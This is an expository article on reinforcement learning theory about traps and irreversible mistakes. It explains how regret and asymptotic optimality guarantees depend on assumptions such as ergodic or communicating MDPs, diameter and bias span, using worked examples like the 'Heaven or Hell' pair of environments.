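# Traps, recoverability and the assumptions behind regret and asymptotic optimality guarantees

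## How a learning agent, its environment and its goal are described

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn to act by trial and error. The agent begins without knowing how its surroundings work. It takes an action, sees what follows, receives a number (the reward) that scores how well it is doing, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers have proved many theorems about how well such agents eventually perform, but these usually assume that mistakes are reversible, and real mistakes often are not. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a robot which drives off a cliff may be unable to learn from the mistake. How much of the theory still holds when mistakes can be permanent depends on exactly what "agent", "environment" and "doing well" mean.

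The standard definitions come from general reinforcement learning, the part of the theory that assumes least about the world.

### The interaction loop

Time runs in discrete steps, $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, the observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. This range is mostly a convenience, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

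The *history* is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the probabilities they give to each action and each observation-reward pair in it.

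A policy on this definition never changes, but an agent following it can still learn because its actions depend on the history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that a single policy can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones, or respond differently to histories that suggest different worlds. An environment's behaviour can also depend on the history. In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current step.

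In general reinforcement learning, an agent has a single history of interaction with its environment, which never resets. Much practical work in the field instead uses episodic tasks, in which, as *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) describes them, the environment resets to an initial state at the end of each episode. An agent that loses a video game, for example, can play the same game again, so it has little reason to be careful. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adopts the single-history protocol for continual learning, so the consequences of actions carry over throughout the agent's lifetime, and acknowledges that this makes learning harder.

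The setting also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions. This is accurate for a chess program but, as Leike acknowledges, often false for a robot, whose computer is a physical object in its environment. Under this assumption, damage to the agent can be represented only indirectly, as a change in its later observations and rewards.

### Value and the effective horizon

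An agent that lives for ever could collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals are useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is discounting. Each step k gets a weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$, and the weights add up to a finite number. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν, given the history $h_{<t}$ before step t, is then

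$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \dots}{\Gamma_t}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that might happen from step t on when π interacts with ν, given that history. Value is thus a weighted average of future rewards, and like the rewards it lies between 0 and 1. An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step has value 0.5 both at step 1 and at step one million.

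The theory depends on the division by $\Gamma_t$. Without it, as Cohen and colleagues observe, the value of every policy would approach zero over time. If the weights shrink by 1% a step, for example, the weight remaining after 1,000 steps is about 1/23,000 of what it was. The difference in value between any two policies would also approach zero, so a theorem that an agent's value approaches the best possible value would hold for even the worst agent.

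The best possible value, $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$, is the highest value that any policy achieves in ν from the given history. Some policy always attains it if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the total weight is finite. Like the agent's own value, it depends on the history, so it may be much lower than it was at the start.

Most of the literature uses geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The remaining weight is then $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, and the value simplifies to $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected sum of $\gamma^k r_{t+k}$ over all $k \ge 0$. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this form.

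Discounting makes the far future count for little, and the *effective horizon* measures how far ahead "far" begins. For a tolerance ε it is the smallest number of steps that carries all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With geometric discounting, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^k$, so the effective horizon is the smallest k for which $\gamma^k \le \varepsilon$. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which gives an effective horizon of 299 steps. An agent that plans 299 steps ahead and ignores everything later misjudges the value of a plan by at most 0.05. If each step lasts a second, almost all the discount weight falls on rewards in the next five minutes.

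The horizon increases sharply with γ, from 29 steps at γ = 0.9 to 2,995 at γ = 0.999. It does not depend on t, so an agent with geometric discounting looks equally far ahead all its life. Some other discount functions give a horizon that lengthens as the agent ages.

### What the agent considers possible

If the agent knew the true environment, written μ, finding the best policy would be a planning problem, which might be hard but would require only computation. The agent does not know μ, so it starts from an *environment class*, a countable set of candidate environments. Nearly all the theory assumes that this class contains μ.

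How strong an assumption it is that the class contains the true environment depends on the class. It would be a bold assumption if the class consisted of three hand-written models of a factory floor. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have in mind something like the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Leike argues that the assumption is weak for this class, because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not.

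A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over the class. It begins with a *prior*, a positive weight w(ν) for each environment ν, with the weights adding up to 1. Averaging all the environments by these weights gives the *Bayes mixture*, written ξ:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu.$$

The mixture behaves like an environment, and its probabilities are the agent's predictions. As the agent gains experience, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of ν by the probability of what just happened under ν, then divides by the probability of the same event under the mixture. The updated weights are the *posterior*.

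For example, an agent may face a machine with two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. In environment A, the right lever gives 1 with probability 2/3 and the left lever with probability 1/3. In environment B, these probabilities are swapped. The agent gives each environment a prior weight of 1/2, pulls the right lever, and receives a reward of 1. This outcome had probability 2/3 in A and 1/2 under the mixture, so the weight of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent now assigns probability (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 to another reward of 1 from the right lever. If the reward had been 0, the weight of A would have dropped to 1/3.

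The value of a policy in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the candidate environments. A policy that maximises this average is *Bayes-optimal* with respect to the prior, and a different prior may make a different policy optimal.

The most ambitious agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent over all computable environments, with a prior that favours environments that short programs can describe. No computer can run it, but it serves as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, although another agent may earn more in a particular environment.

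The assumption that the class contains the true environment fails for any world that contains an AIXI. AIXI is not computable, so such a world is not computable either and falls outside the class that AIXI considers.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the reinforcement learning literature uses a much narrower model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In an MDP the agent always sees the current state of the environment, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action. Many old Atari games fit this description if the state consists of the last four frames, since these show where everything is and which way it is moving. The two-lever machine is an MDP with a single state. Machines like it are called *bandits*, after the one-armed bandits in casinos.

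Most everyday situations do not fit the MDP model, because what the agent currently observes leaves out information it needs. A shopper in a supermarket, for example, has to remember what is missing at home, because nothing in the shop displays it. A partially observable MDP models such cases with a hidden state that drives events and observations that give the agent only partial information about that state. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents the general setting as a partially observable MDP. This need not lose any generality, because any environment becomes a partially observable MDP if the whole history is used as the state.

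A history grows at every step, so an agent that treats its history as the state never meets the same state twice. Learning algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting each state many times. Here the agent must instead learn about its present situation from earlier, different ones.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, regard the MDP as antithetical to the aims of continual learning. They object just as firmly to the field's focus on optimal policies and to expected total reward as the main measure of performance. General reinforcement learning drops the MDP but keeps the optimal policy and expected reward, so part of their criticism applies to it too.

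### Why the agent has to explore

An agent *exploits* when it takes the action that looks best given what it knows. It *explores* when it takes an action that may well be worse, to find out whether it is. An agent gives up reward when it explores, which raises the question of whether it could do without exploring.

Usually it could not. In the two-lever example, the right lever still pays 2/3 of the time and the left one 1/3, but now the agent does not know how the levers are related. It pulls each lever once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average payout so far. With probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, the right lever pays nothing on its one trial while the left lever pays. The right lever's average is then zero, and the left lever's average can never fall that low because it has paid once. So the agent pulls the left lever forever, losing on average a third of a unit of reward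 at every step. More time does not help, because the agent could only correct its error with data from the right lever, which it no longer pulls. A longer trial period does not solve the problem either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that failures of this sort keep a substantial probability even when the agent starts with many samples of each lever.

The earlier version of the machine, with only environments A and B, does not have this problem, because every pull of one lever is also evidence about the other. An agent that never explores on purpose will still find the better lever. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes when this holds for bandits with a finite set of candidate environments. Pure exploitation succeeds, whatever data the agent starts with, exactly when learning a bad lever's true average payout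 is enough to show that it is bad. It can fail whenever the set contains what the paper calls a decoy, a candidate environment in which the bad lever has the same average payout as in reality but is the best lever available. An agent that comes to believe in the decoy keeps pulling the bad lever and sees nothing to contradict its belief. For most bandit problems of interest, pure exploitation can get stuck in this way, with a probability that may be small but is not zero.

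Something similar holds well beyond bandits. Leike proves that if the class contains the true environment, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This doesn't guarantee success, because it covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent stuck on the bad lever predicts that lever's payouts extremely well, but it can stay wrong forever about anything it doesn't try.

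A Bayes-optimal agent explores to some extent without being told to, because information that is likely to improve later decisions raises expected reward. It stops exploring once it expects to gain less reward from further information than it would give up to gather it, and it may still be mistaken when it stops.

An agent that wants to find the best behaviour has to try actions whose results it cannot foresee. In a bandit this is safe enough, because a wasted pull loses at most one unit of reward and both levers are still there at the next step. In a general environment, an untried action may lead into a trap, a situation from which no later behaviour can recover the long-run reward that was available before. The agent cannot tell in advance which actions lead to traps, because it would have to explore to find out. The question is then what can be guaranteed for an agent that does not know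 its environment and cannot start over.

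## Regret, and how a single trap makes it grow without limit

The usual way to judge a learning agent is to compare it with an agent that had nothing to learn. The gap between the two is the learner's *regret*. For a policy π in the true environment μ, Leike and colleagues define the regret over the first T steps as

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\left[r_1 + \dots + r_T\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\left[r_1 + \dots + r_T\right].$$

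The symbol "sup" stands for the highest expected total reward that any policy π′ can collect in those T steps. Regret is that total minus the agent's own expected total. Rewards are not discounted here. Regret is never negative, because the agent's own policy is one of the policies π′.

The most important part of the definition is that both expectations start at step 1. The rival acts in a separate run of the same environment, as if it had known μ from the beginning, so it has its own history and never inherits the agent's situation or mistakes. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the benchmark as the score of an agent "that knows everything in advance".

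No learner can match such a rival at the start, so nobody asks for zero regret. The usual requirement is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per step goes to zero. An agent with regret √T has lost 100 units after 10,000 steps, or 1% of a unit per step, and 1,000 units after a million steps, or 0.1% of a unit per step. The two-lever agent that stops exploring after one pull of each lever does not meet this standard, because it has a 1/9 chance of losing a third of a unit per step, which makes its regret at least about T/27. Regret that grows in proportion to T is called *linear*, and its average per step does not go to zero.

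Bandits allow sublinear regret, given enough exploration. Environments in general do not.

### Heaven or Hell

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a very small example. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to another state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment has the same structure with a and b exchanged. The agent may know that it is in one of these two environments, but not which one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Hutter had already used a nearly identical pair in 2000 to show that no single system can perform well in both.

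Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is a. Where a is the safe action, the agent starts with b with probability 1 − p and then loses everything, so its regret is at least (1 − p)T. In the other environment its regret is at least pT. The two figures add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that starts with a nine times out of ten has a regret of at least 100 in one environment and 900 in the other. An agent that tosses a fair coin can get 500 in both, and no algorithm has a better worst case. (In the version by Plaut and colleagues the first action itself costs nothing, so the total at stake is T − 1.)

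This holds for every algorithm because the agent must choose its first action before it has observed anything. More computation doesn't help, since the agent has no data to distinguish the two environments, and randomizing the choice only shifts regret from one environment to the other. A single reward then reveals which environment the agent is in, but an agent in Hell can do nothing with that information.

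Playing safe can also lead to linear regret. Suppose the agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and one untried action that leads either to a reward of 1 for ever or to a reward of 0 for ever. As Plaut and colleagues put it, the agent cannot neglect the untried action, which might lead to paradise, and cannot risk it either. If the agent first tries the action at step τ and it is good, the agent has lost half a unit on each of the τ − 1 earlier steps. If the action is bad, the agent loses half a unit on every step from τ to T. These two losses add up to T/2 for any τ, so the agent loses at least T/4 in the worse case. If the agent never tries the action, it loses T/2 when the action is good, which is also linear regret.

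The number of possibilities does not determine whether regret keeps growing. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes, besides the heaven-and-hell pair, a class of environments in which one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. An agent must try the actions one at a time, and in the worst case it makes N − 1 errors before it finds the right one. With a million actions this is very slow, but regret stops growing when the search ends, so it is sublinear. In Heaven or Hell, regret never stops growing, even though there are only two environments and two actions.

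### What counts as a trap

Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it forces a linear lower bound on regret. The same paper gives a criterion for actions. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s, with geometric discounting at rate γ. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the limit of this value as γ goes to 1 and the agent becomes more patient, which exists in every finite MDP. An action enters a trap if its Q⁰ is lower than that of the best action in the same state. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses the word more loosely, for parts of the environment that the agent cannot escape and where rewards may be very low.

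In Heaven or Hell these definitions agree. They come apart elsewhere:

| What the action leads to | Forces linear regret | Lowers the best value as γ → 1 | No way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 for ever | yes | yes | yes |
| A locked room that pays 1 at every step | no | no | yes |
| A permanent drop in reward from 1 to 0.99 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1,000 steps without reward, then reward 1 again | no | no | no |

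Having no exit does not by itself make the locked room harmful, since heaven has no exit either. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) trace the difficulty of active learning to traps. They likewise require only that an agent can get back to high rewards from wherever it is, not that it can return to the same state.

A permanent drop is a trap by every definition in the table, even when the drop is small. A robot with a slightly scratched lens loses 0.01 units per step, or 10,000 units in a million steps, while a robot at the bottom of a cliff loses the whole million. Both losses grow linearly with the number of steps T, so a guarantee of sublinear regret rules out both. For the same reason, a theorem that linear regret is unavoidable may concern only losses as small as the scratch's, and the reader has to check the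 constant in front of T to find out. An irreversible loss that occurs only once is not a trap. If a robot uses up its only spare battery and loses 50 units in total as a result, its regret from that mistake is 50 after a thousand steps and still 50 after a billion.

In the case of the long way back, the best achievable value after the mistake is $\gamma^{1000}$, which is about 0.00004 for γ = 0.99, 0.37 for γ = 0.999 and 0.90 for γ = 0.9999. This value approaches 1 as γ does, so the mistake does not lead to a trap. Yet an agent that will run for only 1,000 steps loses exactly as much as it would in a real one. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) describes a related case, in which two regions lie at the ends of a corridor of N states and each state in the corridor gives a reward of −1. The agent starts in a region that gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, while the other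 gives between 2 and 3. The agent should cross if it has far more than N steps left, but stay if it has N or fewer. Whether a region is bad to be stuck in therefore depends on how much time is left, and taking the limit γ → 1 assumes that there is always enough. Kosoy's regret bound accounts for mistakes of this kind with a separate quantity, which measures how much value the agent can lose through a nonfatal error.

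The limit is still worth taking because an agent with a fixed discount rate may knowingly enter a trap. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for 300 steps and 0 ever after, while another gives 1/2 forever. At γ = 0.99 the first has a value of about 0.95 and the second a value of 0.5, so the optimal policy for that discount rate takes the first. From step 301 on, it forgoes a reward of 1/2 per step. Leike and colleagues point out that for this reason even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret in an environment that does not allow recovery.

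Bad luck differs from a mistake. If every available action has the same one-in-ten chance of wrecking the robot, no action has a lower Q⁰ than another, so none is a mistake by Kosoy's criterion for actions. The risk doesn't add to regret either, because the rival faces the same odds. Low regret means doing about as well as possible, and in some environments the best possible result includes a considerable risk of disaster.

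### Scoring rules under which the trap disappears

Many theorems in reinforcement learning promise low regret without contradicting the T/2 bound. Some assume there are no traps. For instance, *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls a learner "no-regret" if its regret is sublinear in every communicating MDP in a given set. An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other. Other theorems allow traps but measure performance differently. An agent that goes to Hell at step 1 and stays there for 10,000 steps has a counterfactual regret of 10,000, but it can still do very well by other measures.

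In the simplest case, the environment resets every 100 steps, so the agent loses 100 units in its first episode, learns which action is safe, and loses nothing afterwards. Kosoy also describes a form of episodic regret without an actual reset. For each episode, it compares the agent with a comparison agent that followed the same policy in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. The comparison agent also starts the second episode in Hell, so the agent's regret is zero from then on. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes end up entering every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

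The same thing happens if the comparison restarts at every step. Liu and Su define

$$\text{Regret}_\gamma(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (1-\gamma)V^{*}(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t,$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total of discounted reward obtainable from $s_t$, the state that the agent has actually reached. In Hell this is 0 and so is the reward, so the agent's score over all 10,000 steps is 1. Liu and Su prove that one algorithm keeps this kind of regret below roughly $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, in any MDP with S states and A actions. They need no assumption about traps, because the measure does not charge for them.

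Plaut and colleagues measure counterfactual regret against a mentor, who may or may not be optimal, and split it into action-based and state-based regret. Action-based regret is the reward the agent loses, in the states it visits, by not doing what the mentor would do there. State-based regret is the loss from being in those states when the mentor would have reached others. A measure that follows the agent's own states leaves out the state-based part. In Heaven or Hell, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the action-based part is zero and the state-based part is the entire T − 1.

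Researchers in online learning found this problem independently. In their setting, a player chooses an action each round and an adversary assigns losses between 0 and 1. The standard definition of regret compares each action with an alternative after the same history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this makes little sense if the adversary reacts to the player's past actions. Their proof uses an example with the same structure as Heaven or Hell. The adversary picks an action y, and if the player opens with y, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise all losses are 0. A player who opens with y with probability p has an expected loss of about pT over T rounds, but its standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within any given round.

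A player can improve its standard regret by harming itself. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds and forever repeats a particular action. The adversary always responds to this action by assigning a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. The algorithm's standard regret stops growing, which is the best possible result, because every alternative now has the same loss in each round. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with the loss another sequence of actions would have incurred if played from the first round. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

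The guarantee becomes possible if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. The player then repeats each chosen action for a batch of more than m rounds. By the end of the batch, the adversary has forgotten all earlier actions, so the player sees how it responds to that action alone. This removes the trap, because no action can do permanent harm. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still relies on the same restriction. Standard regret is not even a rough substitute for policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that for some adversaries, a sequence of actions can have sublinear standard regret but linear policy regret, or the reverse.

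A third family of guarantees counts bad steps instead of adding up lost reward. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) gives the standard definition, which comes from Kakade. A step counts if the agent's policy, from its current state, is worse than the best policy by more than ε. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* (for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the count stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The agent in Hell has a count of one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) notes that an algorithm that makes a few large errors will do well on this count and badly on regret. Falling into a trap is the extreme case, with a single large error. The count is also a poor measure of how much the agent knows. *Success Probability of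 Exploration* (2016) observes that an agent with a small count may still need infinitely many steps to find a policy that is good from every state.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that counting one wrong decision, instead of a loss of T rewards, is in a sense fairer, because an agent with too little information to decide correctly should not be blamed too much. This seems right as a judgement of the agent's reasoning, since an agent that guesses wrong in Heaven or Hell could not have avoided the error. But people deciding whether to switch on a machine mostly want to know what will happen, not whether the machine would be to blame. Plaut and colleagues make this point with the example of a robotic vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

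### Worst-case regret, Bayesian regret and learnability

Regret is defined for one policy in one environment. Over a class of environments, a policy's *worst-case* regret is its highest regret in the class, and its *Bayesian* regret is its average regret weighted by a prior. Leike and colleagues call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it. The corresponding requirement for a prior is that some algorithm's Bayesian regret per step goes to zero.

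Give weight w to the environment in which a is safe and 1 − w to its mirror image. An agent that starts with a with probability p, and never errs afterwards, has a Bayesian regret of

$$w(1-p)T + (1-w)pT.$$

If w = 1/2, the Bayesian regret is T/2 for every p, so a coin toss is no better here than always choosing a. If w = 0.99, the best choice is always a, which gives a Bayesian regret of T/100 and a worst-case regret of T. The prior greatly affects the constant, but Bayesian regret is always at least min(w, 1 − w)·T, which grows linearly in T as long as both weights are positive. The same bound holds when the prior covers other environments, with w and 1 − w replaced by the weights of these two, because regret in the others cannot be negative. A prior that gives positive weight to both environments in such a pair is therefore unlearnable, since even the Bayes-optimal agent has linear regret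 under it.

Both environments are computable, since a few lines of code can describe each. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that the class of all computable environments therefore has no *self-optimising* policy, which is a policy that approaches the best possible performance in every environment in the class.

For finite classes, the two kinds of regret agree on what is learnable. Kosoy proves a bound on the average regret over N equally weighted hypotheses and notes that multiplying it by another factor of N gives a worst-case bound, since no single term can exceed the sum. An infinite class can be learnable under Bayesian regret but not under worst-case regret. For example, an agent might face infinitely many levers, only one of which gives a reward. If it tries them in order and lever n is the good one, it finds that lever after n − 1 failures. Its regret is therefore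 sublinear in every environment, and its Bayesian regret per step goes to zero under any prior. But for every T, there are environments where the good lever comes after lever T, so the agent has earned nothing by step T. The worst-case regret at step T is therefore T, even though there are no traps.

Traps do not always make a prior unlearnable. If a sign at the entrance shows which action leads to Heaven, an agent that can read the sign has no regret, although both environments still contain a Hell. Traps make a prior unlearnable when the agent cannot tell two environments apart before it has to choose an action that could trap it.

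Suppose the agent can run a noisy test that takes one step, gives no reward, and identifies the safe action correctly two times out of three. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority of k tests is wrong is at most $e^{-k/18}$. An agent that knows it will act for T steps can run about 18 ln T tests and then follow the majority. Its chance of error is then at most 1/T, so the trap adds at most one unit to its expected regret. For a million steps, this takes about 250 tests, and total regret is also about 250. More data does help here, because the agent collects it before making the irreversible choice.

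An agent that does not know how long it will live cannot guarantee sublinear regret here. It has to stop testing and choose at some point, because testing forever earns nothing. But any finite run of test results could have come from either environment, so the agent has a fixed positive chance of choosing wrongly, and its regret grows linearly with T even if that chance is small. The problem is therefore learnable if agents can adapt their caution to their lifetime, but not if a single policy must serve for all lifetimes. Kosoy's guarantee applies to the first case, since it lets the policy depend on γ, and the algorithm needs new settings whenever the planning horizon changes.

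## Ergodic, communicating and recoverable environments

Heaven or Hell makes sublinear regret impossible, so any theorem that guarantees sublinear regret has to exclude such pairs of environments. Most do this by assuming that the agent can always get from one part of the environment to another. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, note that sublinear bounds are impossible in a setting without resets unless some such assumption is made. Some versions of the assumption are much stronger than others.

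### Four classes of Markov decision process

An MDP is *ergodic* if the agent keeps returning to every state under every stationary policy, meaning one whose action depends only on the current state. For example, suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a workshop. At each step it chooses to stay or to go to the other room, but the floor is slippery and it ends up in the wrong room one time in ten. This MDP is ergodic because the robot will keep visiting both rooms whatever it chooses.

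If the floor is dry, the robot always ends up in the room it chooses. It can stay in the kitchen forever and never visit the workshop, so the MDP is no longer ergodic. It is still *communicating*, because for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

Now suppose the robot starts in a packing crate. Any action there moves it to the kitchen, and no action returns it to the crate. This MDP is not communicating, but it is *weakly communicating* because its states divide into a communicating set and a set of states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

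Finally, if we add a cellar that the robot can drop into from the kitchen but can't leave, the robot can stay upstairs forever or end up in the cellar for good, depending on its policy, so the MDP is not even weakly communicating. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) call the general case *multichain*. A multichain MDP may have several separate communicating sets with different best average rewards. A theorem about all multichain MDPs would have to hold however the states connect.

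Each class contains the one before it, and traps appear only in the last. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) notes that in a weakly communicating MDP the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. No action can therefore lower it, whatever the rewards are. In the house with a cellar, the drop is a trap if the cellar gives less reward than the rooms upstairs, but it is the right choice if the cellar gives more, like the locked room that gives a reward of 1 at every step. So an MDP can fail all three assumptions and still contain no trap.

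### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Authors use the word "ergodic" differently. Cohen and colleagues, like Ryabko and Hutter, call an MDP ergodic if, for every pair of states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1, which is the definition of communicating. Leike and colleagues mean that the agent returns to its starting state regardless of the policy. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) also reserves the word for MDPs in which every policy reaches every state. The robot on the dry floor is ergodic in the first sense but not the second.

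This can mislead a reader about how strong a theorem is. Leike, for example, presents a well-known regret bound as a result about ergodic MDPs, although it needs only a communicating MDP. Under the strict definition of ergodic, even the most careful policy keeps visiting every state, including the dangerous ones, so an agent would learn about all of them without the deliberate exploration that a communicating MDP requires.

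Neither assumption fits the real world well. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot arm can violate the weaker one just by pushing an object out of its reach. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because it disregards catastrophes. By comparison, an algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise.

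### The diameter

Regret bounds for communicating MDPs depend on how long it takes to get around. Jaksch and colleagues define the *diameter* of an MDP as

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[T(s' \mid \pi, s)\right],$$

where $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the first step at which policy π, starting from s, reaches s′. For each pair of states, one takes the fastest policy, and D is the average travel time for the worst pair. For the robot on the dry floor, D = 1. If the door between the rooms opens on only one try in a hundred, D = 100. An MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite.

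Let ρ* be the best long-run average reward. Jaksch and colleagues define regret as Tρ* minus the reward collected in T steps. The best expected total reward for T steps differs from Tρ* by at most a constant multiple of the diameter D, so this definition is nearly the same as the one in the previous section.

UCRL2 is an optimistic algorithm. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses these counts to work out which MDPs are still statistically plausible. It picks the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It updates its estimates and picks again when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last update. If the chosen MDP overestimates the achievable reward, following its policy produces data that reveal the error.

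With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret in an MDP with S states and A actions is at most

$$34 \cdot D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

for every starting state and every T > 1. A rough calculation shows where D comes in. After N trials of an action in a state, the total error in the estimated transition probabilities is about √(S/N). Summed over all trials of all SA combinations of state and action, this comes to at most about S√(AT). An error matters to the extent that landing in one state is worse than landing in another. That difference is at most about D, because the agent can travel from the bad state to the good one in D steps on average, and it loses at most one unit per step on the way. Multiplying the two gives DS√(AT).

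The bound can be finite and still useless. Suppose a robot with ten states and ten actions acts once per second and must wait a day for repairs after a breakdown, so that D = 86,400. With δ = 0.01, the bound stays above T until T is about 4 × 10¹⁷, or 12 billion years. Regret can never exceed T, so the bound gives no information about the robot's regret before then. The T at which the bound becomes informative grows slightly faster than the square of D. If nobody can repair the robot, D is infinite and the bound is uninformative for every T.

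Most of those 12 billion years come from looseness in the analysis, but not all, because Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least $20\log_A S$, and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. At T = DSA, which the robot reaches after 100 days, the square root equals T, so the expected regret averages at least 0.015 per step.

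The lower bound also shows that it is not enough to know that D is finite. For every large T, there is an MDP with D = T/(SA) in which the algorithm's regret after T steps is at least 1.5% of T. Regret may eventually become sublinear in each of these MDPs, but there is no T after which it is below 1.5% of T in all of them.

### Bias span and unreachable states

The diameter overstates the difficulty of some environments because it includes the time needed to reach places not worth reaching. If the workshop has a cupboard that takes 1,000 tries to open and contains nothing useful, D is at least 1,000, but an agent that never opens the cupboard loses nothing.

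The *bias span* leaves out such detours. The bias of a state, $h^*(s)$, is how much more or less than the long-run average an optimal agent starting there is expected to earn in total. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias, so it measures how much more the best starting state is worth than the worst. The cupboard hardly changes it, while the day of repairs may raise it by tens of thousands of units. The bias span is never larger than D, and it is finite even when some states are unreachable and D is infinite. According to Zamir and colleagues, the best algorithms now achieve regret of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is as low as possible in the worst case.

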